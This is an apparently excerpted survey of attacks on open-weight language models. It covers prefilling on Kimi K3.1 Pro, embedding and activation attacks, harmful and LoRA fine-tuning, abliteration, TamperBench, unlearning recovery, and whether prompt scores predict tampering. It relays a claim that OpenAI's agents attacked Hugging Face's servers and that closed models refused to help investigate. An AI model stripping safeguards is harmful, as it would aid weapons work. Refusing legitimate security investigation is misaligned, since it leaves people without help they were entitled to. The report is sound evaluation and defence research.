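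### Kimi K3.1 Pro

A newer test shows that a model's refusal rate on direct requests can be a poor measure of its robustness. In November 2026, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that Moonshot AI's flagship model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% when they wrote the opening of its answer. The requests covered chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and the researchers used the same short opening every time.

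In the earlier study, openings that named the request generally worked better than generic ones. Here a single fixed text was enough, so an attacker would not have to adapt it to each new request. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's report on another open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, explains that once someone shares a reusable attack string, people with little skill can produce harmful content in large amounts.

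According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November. FAR.AI published its results five days later. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the weights are on Hugging Face and gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 5.6 terabytes, which would fill the memory of seventy 80 GB graphics processors. Very few people can run the model at home, but the licence lets others use, modify and redistribute it, so an attacker could rent the hardware or look for a company that hosts the model and accepts prefills.

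Prefilling can only draw out knowledge already in a model. According to Metro Libre, Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the model's training to limit malicious use. The effect seems modest, since the released model solves 81% of the problems in one cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 90.5% for the version without the restriction.

### Prefilling on hosted services

Prefilling does not always require a copy of the weights, because several providers support it through their APIs, as Struppek and colleagues note. Kien Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro, explains that programmers use it to control the format of an answer, for example by supplying the first character of a structured data file or a phrase that skips the model's preamble. Anthropic used to recommend prefilling for such purposes but removed the feature as of Claude 4.6, and its API now returns an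 error if a request includes the start of an answer.

API access therefore allows some of the same attacks as full access. If a service accepts prefills, a benchmark that omits them underestimates what an ordinary customer can do. But the provider still has its filters and control over accounts, and it can stop accepting prefills, as Anthropic did.

Open-weight users also have full control over sampling. *Soft Prompt Threats*, a 2024 paper on attacks through the model's internal representation of text, cites work by Huang and colleagues in which changing only the sampling settings could trigger harmful behaviour. In the paper's own experiments, described below, repeated sampling could also bring back knowledge that a model had supposedly lost.

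### Embedding attacks

A language model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with an embedding, a vector of several thousand numbers. All later computation uses these vectors. A person who runs the model can skip the table and supply any vectors they like, including ones that typed text cannot produce.

In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues identified embedding attacks as a threat to open models that most research had overlooked. Most threat models focused on attacks that would transfer to hosted services, which embedding attacks do not. The services usually accept only text, and each model has its own embedding table, so vectors computed for one model do not work directly on another.

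The attack minimises the same loss L as GCG, but it adds vectors e to the request in place of a text suffix. In each step it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every number in e, and then updates all of them together:

e_new = e − α × sign(∇L(e))

Here ∇L(e) is the gradient of the loss, and the sign of each entry shows whether raising the corresponding number in e would raise or lower the loss. The attack moves every number by the same small amount α in the direction that should lower the loss.

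Adjusting vectors takes far less computation than searching over words. Replacing one token with another is a large change, and the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of large changes, so GCG has to check many candidates in each round. Vectors can move in small steps, for which the gradient is a good guide, so each step takes only one forward and one backward pass through the model. The attacker can also move the vectors as far as they like because, unlike in most attacks on image classifiers, the change doesn't have to go unnoticed.

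In the 2023 experiments, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with the target opening for every request in the AdvBench set, after an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes. The attack was several orders of magnitude faster than the text attacks of the time. However, this success rate only measures whether the model started to comply, and Schwinn and colleagues saw that it sometimes lapsed into repeating one phrase afterwards.

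Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, looked more closely at the full answers. They tested four chat models with about 7 billion parameters each and measured success mainly by checking answers for standard refusal phrases. They also used a separate program to score the answers for toxicity, and measured perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable. Toxicity rose significantly for three of the models, and the attacked models' answers were more predictable than their normal ones. This is some evidence that the attack does not wreck the output, though repetitive text is also very predictable. They did not check whether the answers were correct.

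The same paper uses Llama 2 to compare the attack with fine-tuning. Schwinn and colleagues computed one universal set of vectors from 130 harmful requests, a quarter of the dataset, and tested it on the rest. Fine-tuning for 50 steps succeeded on 88.8% of the test requests. The embedding attack matched this after 30 steps and reached 93.6% after 90, with much less memory. It also needed no examples of harmful answers, because it optimized only for a compliant opening.

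This makes embedding attacks look at least as strong as fine-tuning, but the comparison favours them somewhat because their vectors came from requests in the same dataset as the test, while the fine-tuned model was trained on a different one. Embedding attacks also did less well in TamperBench, which tested them alongside attacks that change the weights. There is better evidence that they need little compute than that they outperform fine-tuning.

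### Recovering knowledge that a model was meant to forget

Unlearning aims to remove particular knowledge from a model, so that the model could not reveal it even if it complied with every request. *Soft Prompt Threats* used embedding attacks to test whether the knowledge was gone. One test used a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The original model answered 34.5% of 55 questions about the books correctly, and the unlearned version answered 3.6%. Under the best embedding attack, the unlearned version gave the right answer to 30.9%.

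The attack could not have just fed the model the answers, because its target openings did not contain them and vectors computed on one set of questions worked nearly as well on a different set, at 28.6%. But the comparison with the original model favors the attacker, who got credit for a question if the right answer appeared in any of many attempts, while the original model had one attempt per question. Sampling 100 answers per question without the embedding attack reached about 28%. Combining the two methods reached 38.2%, more than the original model, so some of the recovered answers may be lucky guesses.

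A second test makes guessing a less likely explanation. The TOFU benchmark consists of invented facts, which a model cannot have learned elsewhere. Schwinn and colleagues taught these to Llama 2 and then used two unlearning methods to remove a small part of them. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how many words it shared with the correct one. Answers to plain questions scored 0.26 and 0.28 for the two methods, and embedding attacks raised the scores to between 0.49 and 0.54. A rise of this size suggests that the unlearning had hidden much of the material without deleting it, although an answer can share words with the correct one and still be wrong.

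Anyone who relies on unlearning to make an open-weight model safe should test it with more than direct questions. Schwinn and colleagues argue that tests for sensitive information should measure whether the answer appears in any of many attempts, because an attacker needs it only once.

### Changing activations while the model runs

A model processes text in layers, each passing a set of activations to the next. Anyone running the model can read and change these activations. *Soft Prompt Threats* includes an attack that only reads them, turning the activations of intermediate layers into words in case an answer appears inside the model but disappears before the output. In the Harry Potter test, this raised the best result from 25.5% to 30.9%, although the first 16 layers contributed nothing.

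A more direct attack changes the model's activations. Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that a single direction in these activations mediates refusal. A direction is a pattern across thousands of numbers, which researchers can find by comparing the activations for harmful requests with those for harmless ones. Subtracting that pattern at each step makes the model much less likely to refuse but leaves the rest of the computation intact. An attacker can also search for a useful change to a later layer's activations, using the same loss as in an embedding attack.

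The effect lasts only as long as the attacker keeps intervening. To make it permanent, an attacker can build the same subtraction into the weights, as refusal-direction removal does. The temporary version is still tampering, even though a check of the model's files would find no changes.

### Why a text benchmark cannot register these attacks

A user's text goes in the user turn, before the marker that opens the model's answer. The user can type a compliant opening there and ask the model to continue from it, but the model still generates the first word of its own answer and can refuse. Only someone who controls the text after the marker can set the answer's first words.

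A benchmark that searches only over text cannot try attacks on a model's embeddings or activations, however long it runs. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so typed text can put only one of 32,000 vectors at each position. Embedding attacks generally find vectors outside this set, and rounding each one to the nearest real token tends to remove the attack's effect. A search over text also misses activation attacks because they change the model's internal state directly instead of its input.

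The practical reasons for leaving these attacks out of benchmarks are weaker than those for leaving out fine-tuning. A benchmark can archive a prefill as easily as a jailbreak string, and a universal embedding attack can be stored as a small table of numbers. Testers can also run prefilling attacks with the benchmark's existing harmful requests. The judge may need some adjustment for reasoning models because it has to assess their reasoning as well as their final answers.

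## Attacks that change the weights

An attacker who changes the weights does the work once, while one who relies on prefilling or an embedding attack has to repeat it each time the model runs. The result is an ordinary model file, but the model refuses less, and people who download a copy need no skill beyond typing a request.

### Harmful fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmful examples minimises the same kind of loss as GCG. The difference is that GCG leaves the weights alone and searches for a suffix, while fine-tuning leaves the text alone and adjusts the weights. The attacker collects n harmful requests, x₁ to xₙ, and a compliant answer to each, y₁ to yₙ. If θ stands for the model's weights, the loss is

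L(θ) = −(1/n) × [log p_θ(y₁ | x₁) + … + log p_θ(yₙ | xₙ)]

and each training step changes the weights as follows:

θ_new = θ − η × ∇L(θ)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. In practice, the software computes each step from a small batch of examples instead of all n.

Harmful fine-tuning undoes safety training by much the same means that produced it. Developers train the model to make refusals more probable after harmful requests, and the attacker reverses that change with further training. The model has little to learn, since it can already write fluent answers and has often learned the relevant facts in pretraining. Qi and colleagues started this line of research in 2023 with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. The TamperBench paper, by Hossain and colleagues, cites it among several studies in which a few harmful examples were enough to suppress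 refusals.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of memory for a large model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper method that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, or adapter. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, and uses their product as a correction:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and columns, or about 16.8 million weights. If B has 10 columns and A has 10 rows, the attacker trains only 81,920 numbers, about 0.5% as many. The attacker can share the adapter as a small separate file or add it permanently to W.

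### Ordinary fine-tuning that erodes safeguards

The full title of Qi and colleagues' paper adds that this happens "even when users do not intend to". Many users fine-tune an open-weight model to teach it, for example, a house style or facts about a company's products. Their data rarely includes refusals of harmful requests, so training doesn't reward the model for continuing to refuse. Training changes whichever weights help with the new text, and refusals may depend on some of those weights.

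TamperBench includes two attacks of this kind, one with full fine-tuning and one with LoRA, both using extracts from books. They raised harm scores with little loss of general ability. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average StrongREJECT score was 0.35 after these two attacks, compared with 0.85 after malicious ones. The 0.35 probably overstates the harm from a typical accident, because Hossain and colleagues searched for the training settings that did the most damage, whereas an ordinary user trains a model once or twice without trying to cause damage. Still, a company that adapts an open-weight model can't assume that the developer's published safety score applies to its own version.

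### Refusal-direction removal

Refusal-direction removal, which grew out of the 2024 work of Arditi and colleagues, makes the subtraction of the refusal direction permanent. Let h be the model's activations at some point in its computation, written as a vector, and let r be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The product h · r measures how strongly the activations point in that direction. The attack subtracts exactly that much:

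h′ = h − (h · r) r

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect. If h = (5, 0) and r = (0.6, 0.8), then h · r = 3, and h′ = (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4). Now h′ · r = 0, so the subtraction removes whatever the model represented along r and leaves anything at right angles to r unchanged. Editing the weights instead stops the layers from producing activations along r.

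This weakens refusal because later layers no longer receive the signal that would lead them to decline. The method is fast because it requires no training, so the attacker doesn't need a set of harmful answers. It did not work completely on the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next in the FAR.AI prefilling study, perhaps because some models also recognise harmful requests in other ways.

People who share these models usually call the method "abliteration", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration".

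### How TamperBench compares the attacks

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama (Meta), Qwen3 (Alibaba) and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Some are base models, which have not had the later training that makes a model an assistant, and five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against attack.

Six of the nine attacks are malicious fine-tuning, two are the harmless fine-tuning on books, and the last is an embedding attack. Each fine-tuning attack uses 1,350 examples. Three of the malicious attacks are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which adds jailbreak-style text to the harmful training examples. Its inventors mixed a small share of such examples into harmless data to get past a fine-tuning service's checks. Someone with the weights faces no such checks, so Hossain and colleagues trained only on harmful examples.

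Search software ran 40 trials for each fine-tuning attack. In each trial, it trained a copy of the model with different settings, such as the learning rate and number of steps, then measured the copy's StrongREJECT score and its accuracy on 560 MMLU-Pro questions. The result for each attack is the most harmful copy within the 10% accuracy limit.

A model that starts at 45% accuracy can lose 4.5 percentage points, but the sampling error of one score on 560 questions is about 2 points, so a few copies near the limit may be wrongly accepted or rejected. The software also searches for the highest harm score without regard to accuracy, and the limit applies only afterwards, so some of the 40 trials go to settings that wreck the model. A search that respected the limit from the start might find a higher harm score within it.

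### What the attacks achieved

For every model, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 within the accuracy limit. Among undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the worst-case scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. A score of 0.86 does not mean that 86% of requests succeeded.

| Attack in TamperBench | What the attacker does | Mean StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|
| Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning | Trains on harmful examples that include an excuse for answering | 0.84 |
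| Harmful full fine-tuning | Trains all weights on harmful examples | 0.82 |
| Harmful LoRA fine-tuning | Trains an adapter on harmful examples | 0.81 |
| Backdoor jailbreak-tuning | Trains on harmful examples that share a fixed phrase | 0.79 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | Trains on harmful examples in French | 0.76 |
| Style-modulation jailbreak-tuning | Trains on harmful examples in a neutral-sounding frame | 0.76 |
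| Embedding attack | Optimises input vectors and leaves the weights alone | Comparatively mild rise in 7–8B models |
| Benign full and LoRA fine-tuning | Trains on extracts from books | Smaller rise than with harmful data |

Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning scored highest on 14 of the 21 models, but its lead over plain fine-tuning is small. It matters more in practice that LoRA came close to full fine-tuning, because an attacker can use the method that needs less compute and lose almost nothing. The French result fits earlier research, cited by Hossain and colleagues, suggesting that models represent safety independently of language. If so, training data in one language can weaken refusals in all of them.

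The embedding attack's low ranking is less certain. One run takes seven or eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack, so Hossain and colleagues tested only one configuration, taken from earlier work, but gave the other attacks 40 attempts per model. In the earlier experiments by Schwinn and colleagues, an embedding attack on Llama 2 did at least as well as a short run of fine-tuning.

A more serious gap is that TamperBench's nine attacks do not include refusal-direction removal, which is common and takes little compute. The FAR.AI results suggest that it would be effective. TamperBench also leaves out prefilling, which does not count as tampering because it does not change the model. Including either attack could raise the worst-case scores.

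More training data would probably raise attack scores too. In a side experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Hossain and colleagues ran 70 trials of a LoRA attack with 64 harmful examples and reached a score of about 0.63. With 3,000 examples, the best trials reached about 0.7. Changing the optimisation algorithm made no difference.

### Why the accuracy limit matters

The limit excludes any copy of Qwen3-8B whose MMLU-Pro accuracy falls below about 53%. Without it, the most harmful copy under full fine-tuning was a broken model whose accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%. Guessing would score about 10%, since each question has ten options. The broken copy might still write confidently about dangerous subjects, but it would probably be wrong about them.

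MMLU-Pro is a reasonable proxy for general ability but a poor one for biology. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, when MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by at least 10%, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% between 79% and 89% of the time. Changes in MMLU-Pro accuracy showed no correlation with changes on LAB-Bench, a test of skills for biological research. A copy could therefore pass the MMLU-Pro limit despite having lost the skills that would make it dangerous in a laboratory, or fail it and still have them.

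### Model size and earlier training

Smaller models tended to have lower harm scores after tampering, but not necessarily because they resisted it better. Averaged over the malicious attacks, the base version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.76, and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.84. The two refused almost equally often, 12% and 10% of the time, and the smaller model scored lower because its answers were vaguer and less convincing.

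Hossain and colleagues found no evidence that larger models are safer. They ran 30 trials of harmful LoRA fine-tuning with 64 examples on two larger models. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Under competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.89. These runs are preliminary and cover only one or two attacks, and today's leading open-weight models have far more than 70 billion parameters.

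Assistant models with safety training resisted tampering slightly better than base models in the Qwen3 family, but in the Llama 3 family they were usually more harmful after tampering. The assistant version of Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 over the malicious attacks and the base version 0.84, though their worst cases were close (0.85 and 0.89). In the Llama 3 family at 8 billion parameters, the two versions refused equally often after tampering, but the assistant gave slightly more specific and convincing answers. Base Llama models often continue the user's text instead of answering it, even after fine-tuning. Training a model to be a good assistant also makes it more useful to someone who has removed its refusals.

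### Models with built-in defences

Any defence of an open-weight model against tampering has to be part of the model at release. Five of the 21 models had such a defence. After malicious attacks, four of them refused between about 9% and 13% of requests, compared with 10% for the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One of the four, ReFAT, simulates refusal-direction removal during training. TamperBench does not include that attack, so ReFAT's poor result does not show how well it resists the threat it was designed for. Another, CRL, did reduce the damage from harmless fine-tuning, from 0.35 to 0.26.

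The fifth model was trained with TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering. It refused 38% of requests after malicious attacks, and its worst-case harm score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But it answered only 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the gap arose because the model often answered in words when the test required a letter. When Hossain and colleagues had a language model regrade the answers, the figure rose to 24%, which is still a large loss of accuracy.

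They then applied seven defences themselves to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which gave another 21 defended models.

| Defence | Result in TamperBench |
|---|---|
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Average harm after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B |
| TAR | Average harm down from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no effect on the other two |
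| CTRL, T-Vaccine | Average harm still at least 0.70 on the Llama models, whose MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 38–46% to 7–9% |

Some of these failures may come from the reimplementation. Hossain and colleagues could not show that their version of RSN-Tune had any effect, but they also saw none when they ran the original code. The damage from CTRL appeared even when they trained on the same data without the defence, so the data or the settings may be the cause. RSN-Tune was also designed only for accidental erosion, and CRL for attacks through prompts and embeddings. Testing them against harmful fine-tuning is still fair if anyone proposes them for open-weight models, because attackers will not limit themselves to the threats the designers considered.

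Booster shows how much a result can depend on the strength of the attack. Let S(θ) be the ordinary safety-training loss and H(θ) the loss on harmful examples, which an attacker wants to lower. During safety training, Booster minimises

S(θ) + λ × [H(θ) − H(θ′)]

where θ′ is the model after one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning. The bracket measures how much that step would help an attacker, and λ sets how much weight the defence gives it. The aim is a model from which harmful training gets little benefit.

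Hossain and colleagues tested Booster against a weak attack and a strong one. The weak attack was limited to 64 training steps, and only 2% of its data was harmful. With its settings tuned for this attack, Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. The base version of Llama-3-8B also started at 0.56, but its score fell only to 0.41. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every version of Booster and TAR they tested ended with a score of at least 0.82. Booster accounts for only one step of further training, so an attacker who can take hundreds of steps on purely harmful data may get past the region it protects.

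The weak attack reasonably approximates a customer slipping a few bad examples past a fine-tuning service, so Booster could be useful to such services. For a downloadable model, reporting only the 0.07 would be badly misleading.

### Modified models in circulation

Refusal-direction removal, or abliteration, is now used well beyond research. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 report by the American broadcaster NPR, puts the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. It cites research by NCITE, a counterterrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found that these models now outnumber those whose safeguards people removed by other means. TamperBench does not test abliteration, which therefore seems to be the most common method in use.

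Other counts are higher because they cover more. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used machine learning to trace links between models and datasets, and found over 11,000 "uncensored" models of all kinds. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) drew on 8,608 repositories, the pages where people publish model files. In September 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that counters terrorist activity online, counted more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards. One model can appear in many repositories, for example in several compressed versions, and a model advertised as uncensored may still refuse harmful requests. These figures are therefore better evidence of growing supply than of the number of distinct dangerous models.

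Free software accounts for much of the growth. In May 2026 the Financial Times tested modified models with Alice, an AI security company. The newspaper used a free tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to its article, reprinted in the Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The modified model then answered questions about a poison that the original had refused to discuss. A modified version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to requests about a chemical attack, wrote code to steal credit card details and produced stories about child sexual abuse.

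These demonstrations came from a newspaper, which published no success rate and no comparison of the models' abilities before and after the safeguards were removed. But they show that removing the safeguards no longer takes an expert. Google acknowledged to the FT that abliteration is "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

The best-known figures for the tool's use come from its author, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann. He told the FT that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, that those models had 13 million downloads, and that he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. He has a reason to present the tool as popular, and downloads overstate the number of users because one person or an automated system can download the same model many times.

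### Tech Against Terrorism's tests

Tech Against Terrorism published the first edition of its benchmark in July 2026. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports that the organization tested 27 models with almost 2,500 single prompts, and that the two abliterated models among them complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

The second edition followed in October. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that the organisation tested 162 models and ranked 134 of them on 627 prompts. The prompts seem to be 209 requests in three versions each, since ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*, drawing on WIRED's reporting, describes more than 200 requests and three rounds. In one round the user openly declared a terrorist purpose, in another the request was part of a covert operation, and in the third the user claimed to be a safety researcher.

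A model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100 for consistent refusal, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. Of the 134 models, 81 failed, including all 13 abliterated models. Another 51 gave some useful advice, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026), and only two, both from Anthropic, passed.

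The scores are more informative than the 13 out of 13 result, because a single bad answer is enough to fail and most of the models failed. Meta's original Llama 3.1 8B scored 97, and an abliterated version scored about 3. The original Falcon3-7B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, scored 99 and declined to help set up a fake charity for a terrorist group, while a modified version offered 12 tactics. CBS News reports that unmodified open-weight models did about as well as closed ones, but ENTER.CO reports that the big companies' closed models did better on average. A buyer can't use an original model's high score to judge how safe a modified copy will be.

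Attackers who modify a model also don't need to lie about who they are. When users claimed to be researchers instead of terrorists, the share of requests that got a usable answer rose from just under 2% to 16.9%. That is a large effect for a prompt-based attack, but it is small compared with a fall from 97 to 3.

ENTER.CO reports that abliterated versions of new models took more than 24 days on average to appear online in 2024, and now take under three. For one Alibaba model, Tech Against Terrorism found such versions within a day, and its researchers ran one on a laptop. A developer who plans to watch for misuse after release and then respond therefore has very little time.

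The benchmark has no equivalent of TamperBench's accuracy limit. Tech Against Terrorism says the benchmark measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, "not whether a person could act on it". A score of 3 therefore shows that the model no longer refuses, but not how good its answers are. The organisation also wants governments and developers to fund independent benchmarks, which would presumably include its own.

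*Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a study from outside that campaign, tested 20 modified models on unsafe requests about subjects such as election disinformation and crime. Unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average, and the modified models complied substantially more often.

Yacine Jernite, head of machine learning and society at Hugging Face, called the October benchmark a useful signal but told CBS News that "abliterated" should not be equated with "harmful". Refusals can also block legitimate work. When Hugging Face investigated the attack on its servers by OpenAI's agents, he said, advanced closed models treated the investigation as an attempted exploit and refused to help, so the company turned to Chinese open-weight models. His example is a good argument against treating every modified model as a weapon, but the modified models are still just as likely to help someone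 who wants a weapon.

### Evidence of actual misuse

There is far more evidence that people make and download these models than that they cause harm with them. Tech Against Terrorism found only one case of extremist use, in which a self-described National Socialist gave a modified model a persona and sold access to it as a chatbot for $14.88, a price that refers to neo-Nazi number codes. The organisation reported no attacks planned with a modified model, although LBC claimed in its headline that extremists strip safety controls "to help plan terror attacks".

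Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker lists more than 30 public cases in which AI was used as an operational assistant in terrorism, extremism or mass violence. These cases are linked to more than 70 deaths. The tracker covers at least 11 AI tools of all kinds, and its published totals do not show how many cases involved modified open-weight models.

NPR's examples are anecdotal. Several people on X said they had used abliterated models to make pornography, and someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended Weidmann's tool to a user who wanted help with scam calls. The evidence for ordinary crime is somewhat stronger, since *Consiglieres in the Shadow* cites earlier research finding that cybercriminals increasingly ran malicious services on uncensored models.

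WXXI News notes that developers cannot monitor models that run on users' own computers, so the lack of documented attacks is only weak reassurance. Others would normally learn of misuse only if the user talked about it or investigators examined the machine.

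## Whether prompt-based scores predict what happens under full access

Prompt-based scores would save a lot of work if they also predicted how a model will fare once someone has its weights. Whether they do is partly a question of logic and partly one for experiments.

### The lower-bound argument

Let A_text be the set of prompt-based attacks and A_full the set of all attacks open to a person with full access, so that A_full contains everything in A_text. Let W(A) stand for the true worst-case harm over a set of attacks A, as in the formula in the first section. Then

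W(A_text) ≤ W(A_full)

because the most harmful prompt is still available to the person with the weights, and adding options cannot lower a maximum. The comparison assumes the same harmful requests, judge, budget and utility constraint on both sides.

A tester observes only the highest harm among the attacks they ran, which can be written S(A). If the judge makes no mistakes, S(A_text) cannot exceed W(A_text), and so

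S(A_text) ≤ W(A_text) ≤ W(A_full)

A prompt-based score is at best a lower bound on the success rate of someone with full access. If prompts succeed on 60% of requests, a holder of the weights can get harmful answers to at least 60%, but if prompts succeed on only 2%, the rate under full access could be anywhere from 2% to 100%. Even the lower bound may not hold if the judge counts harmless answers as harmful, because the measured score can then be higher than the true one.

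### When measured scores come out in the other order

A measured tampering score will not necessarily be higher than a measured prompt score, because both come from limited searches and the tester may have searched harder in one case than the other.

The prompt-security review *SoK*, by Hong, Wu and colleagues, tested 20 attacks on five open-weight models, all of them prompt-based. Sixteen need only API access, and the other four use the model's internals to find a prompt. On Qwen3-8B, the best of the 16 succeeded on 97% of requests and the best of the four on only 78%. On the other four models the attacks that used internals did better, though for one of them the margin was a single percentage point. People who have Qwen3-8B's weights can use all 20 attacks and get at least 97%, so the 78% does not mean the model is safer against them. A tester who wants a figure for full access should take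 the highest result among all the attacks tried, whatever access they needed.

Small choices in the search can greatly affect the result. One of the 16 attacks uses a second language model as an assistant. When Hong, Wu and colleagues changed only that assistant, the attack's success rate against Qwen3-8B rose from 27% to 61%.

A prompt-based score can also be low because the model is not very capable. Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of plainly worded requests, but to an average of only 24.8% after the 16 attacks had rewritten them. It sometimes could not understand requests disguised as code or spelled backwards. This limitation does not protect the model against fine-tuning, because the attacker can still ask in plain words.

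### Eight unlearning methods against eleven attacks

Che and colleagues tested how much the two kinds of score differ in practice on models that had been through unlearning. They used eight methods to suppress Llama-3-8B-Instruct's knowledge of hazardous biology. For each method they kept eight checkpoints (copies of the model from successive stages of training), and they added one published model, for a total of 65. They measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

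Each model faced five input attacks and six tampering attacks. The input attacks were GCG, its predecessor AutoPrompt, a version of PAIR, a search guided by the probability the model assigns to the text, and a prompt written by hand. The tampering attacks altered the embeddings, altered the activations of a later layer, deleted the 15% of weights that seemed least important, or fine-tuned the model. The three kinds of fine-tuning were LoRA on ordinary encyclopedia text, LoRA on biology papers, and full fine-tuning on biology papers. Every attack had to work across all the questions, so none could succeed by including the answer to a particular one.

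The method that came out best before any attack was representation rerouting, also known as circuit breaking. It trains the model so that hazardous topics produce internal representations unlike the original ones. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 0.70 to 0.26, which is close to guessing, with little loss of general ability. The best input attack raised it to 0.28, and the best tampering attack raised it to 0.66. The share of the lost accuracy that an attack recovers is

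(accuracy under attack − accuracy after unlearning) ÷ (original accuracy − accuracy after unlearning)

The ratio is 0.02 ÷ 0.44, or about 5%, for the best input attack and 0.40 ÷ 0.44, or about 91%, for the best tampering attack. A developer who had tested only with prompts would have concluded that almost all of the knowledge was gone.

The last column of this table applies the same formula to the best checkpoint from each method.

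| Method | What the training does | After unlearning | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Recovered by input / tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | Raises the loss on hazardous text and keeps it low on other text | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 4% / 93% |
| RMU | Disturbs activations on hazardous text | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 18% / 70% |
| RMU + LAT | Adds simulated attacks on activations to RMU | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 18% / 84% |
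| RepNoise | Pushes hazardous representations towards random noise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 2% / 88% |
| ELM | Imitates a model that lacks the knowledge | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 30% / 102% |
| Representation rerouting | Replaces hazardous representations with unrelated ones | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 5% / 91% |
| TAR | Simulates fine-tuning attacks during training | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 2% / 19% |
| PB&J | Removes directions in the activations that the hazardous text relies on | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 3% / 85% |

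RepNoise, TAR and PB&J score almost the same under prompt attacks, but tampering recovered 88% of the accuracy lost with RepNoise, 19% with TAR and 85% with PB&J. RMU looks weaker than RepNoise under prompt attacks but stronger under tampering. TAR's resistance to tampering is of little use here, because the TAR and GradDiff models often struggled to write fluently.

Fine-tuning on biology papers probably raised accuracy mostly by recovering what the models already knew, rather than by teaching them new biology. One attack was a single training step on 64 examples of non-hazardous biology text, and it raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. It is hard to see how one step could teach so much. Che and colleagues write that none of their fine-tuning attacks took more than 16 steps, although their appendix lists some with 25 or 50. This discrepancy does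 not affect the single-step result.

More computation does not explain why the tampering attacks were more successful, either. GCG needed between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes to find its text, while the longest fine-tuning attack took 50 training steps.

### How much the attacks have in common

One attack's results can substitute for another's only if the two are correlated across models. Che and colleagues tabulated the gain in accuracy from each attack on each model, then ran a principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying scores that can reproduce most of the table. They gave more weight to models with better unlearning. Three components explained 89% of the variation across the 11 attacks.

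That result is weaker evidence than it seems that prompt-based scores can predict tampering results. The success rates of the five prompt attacks had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with each other (1 would mean that they rose and fell in exact proportion), so five of the 11 columns contain nearly the same information. The tampering attacks had weaker and more varied correlations, both with each other and with the prompt attacks. The component that captures the most variation seems to separate harmful fine-tuning from everything else. Adding a fifth prompt attack to the first four therefore provides little new information, and even all five together do not predict the results of harmful fine-tuning well.

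When embedding attacks, changes to activations, pruning or harmless fine-tuning recovered more knowledge from a model, prompt attacks tended to recover more from it too. A prompt-based score therefore gives some indication of how much knowledge these kinds of tampering can recover, but other kinds recovered the most.

### From tampering results to unknown prompts

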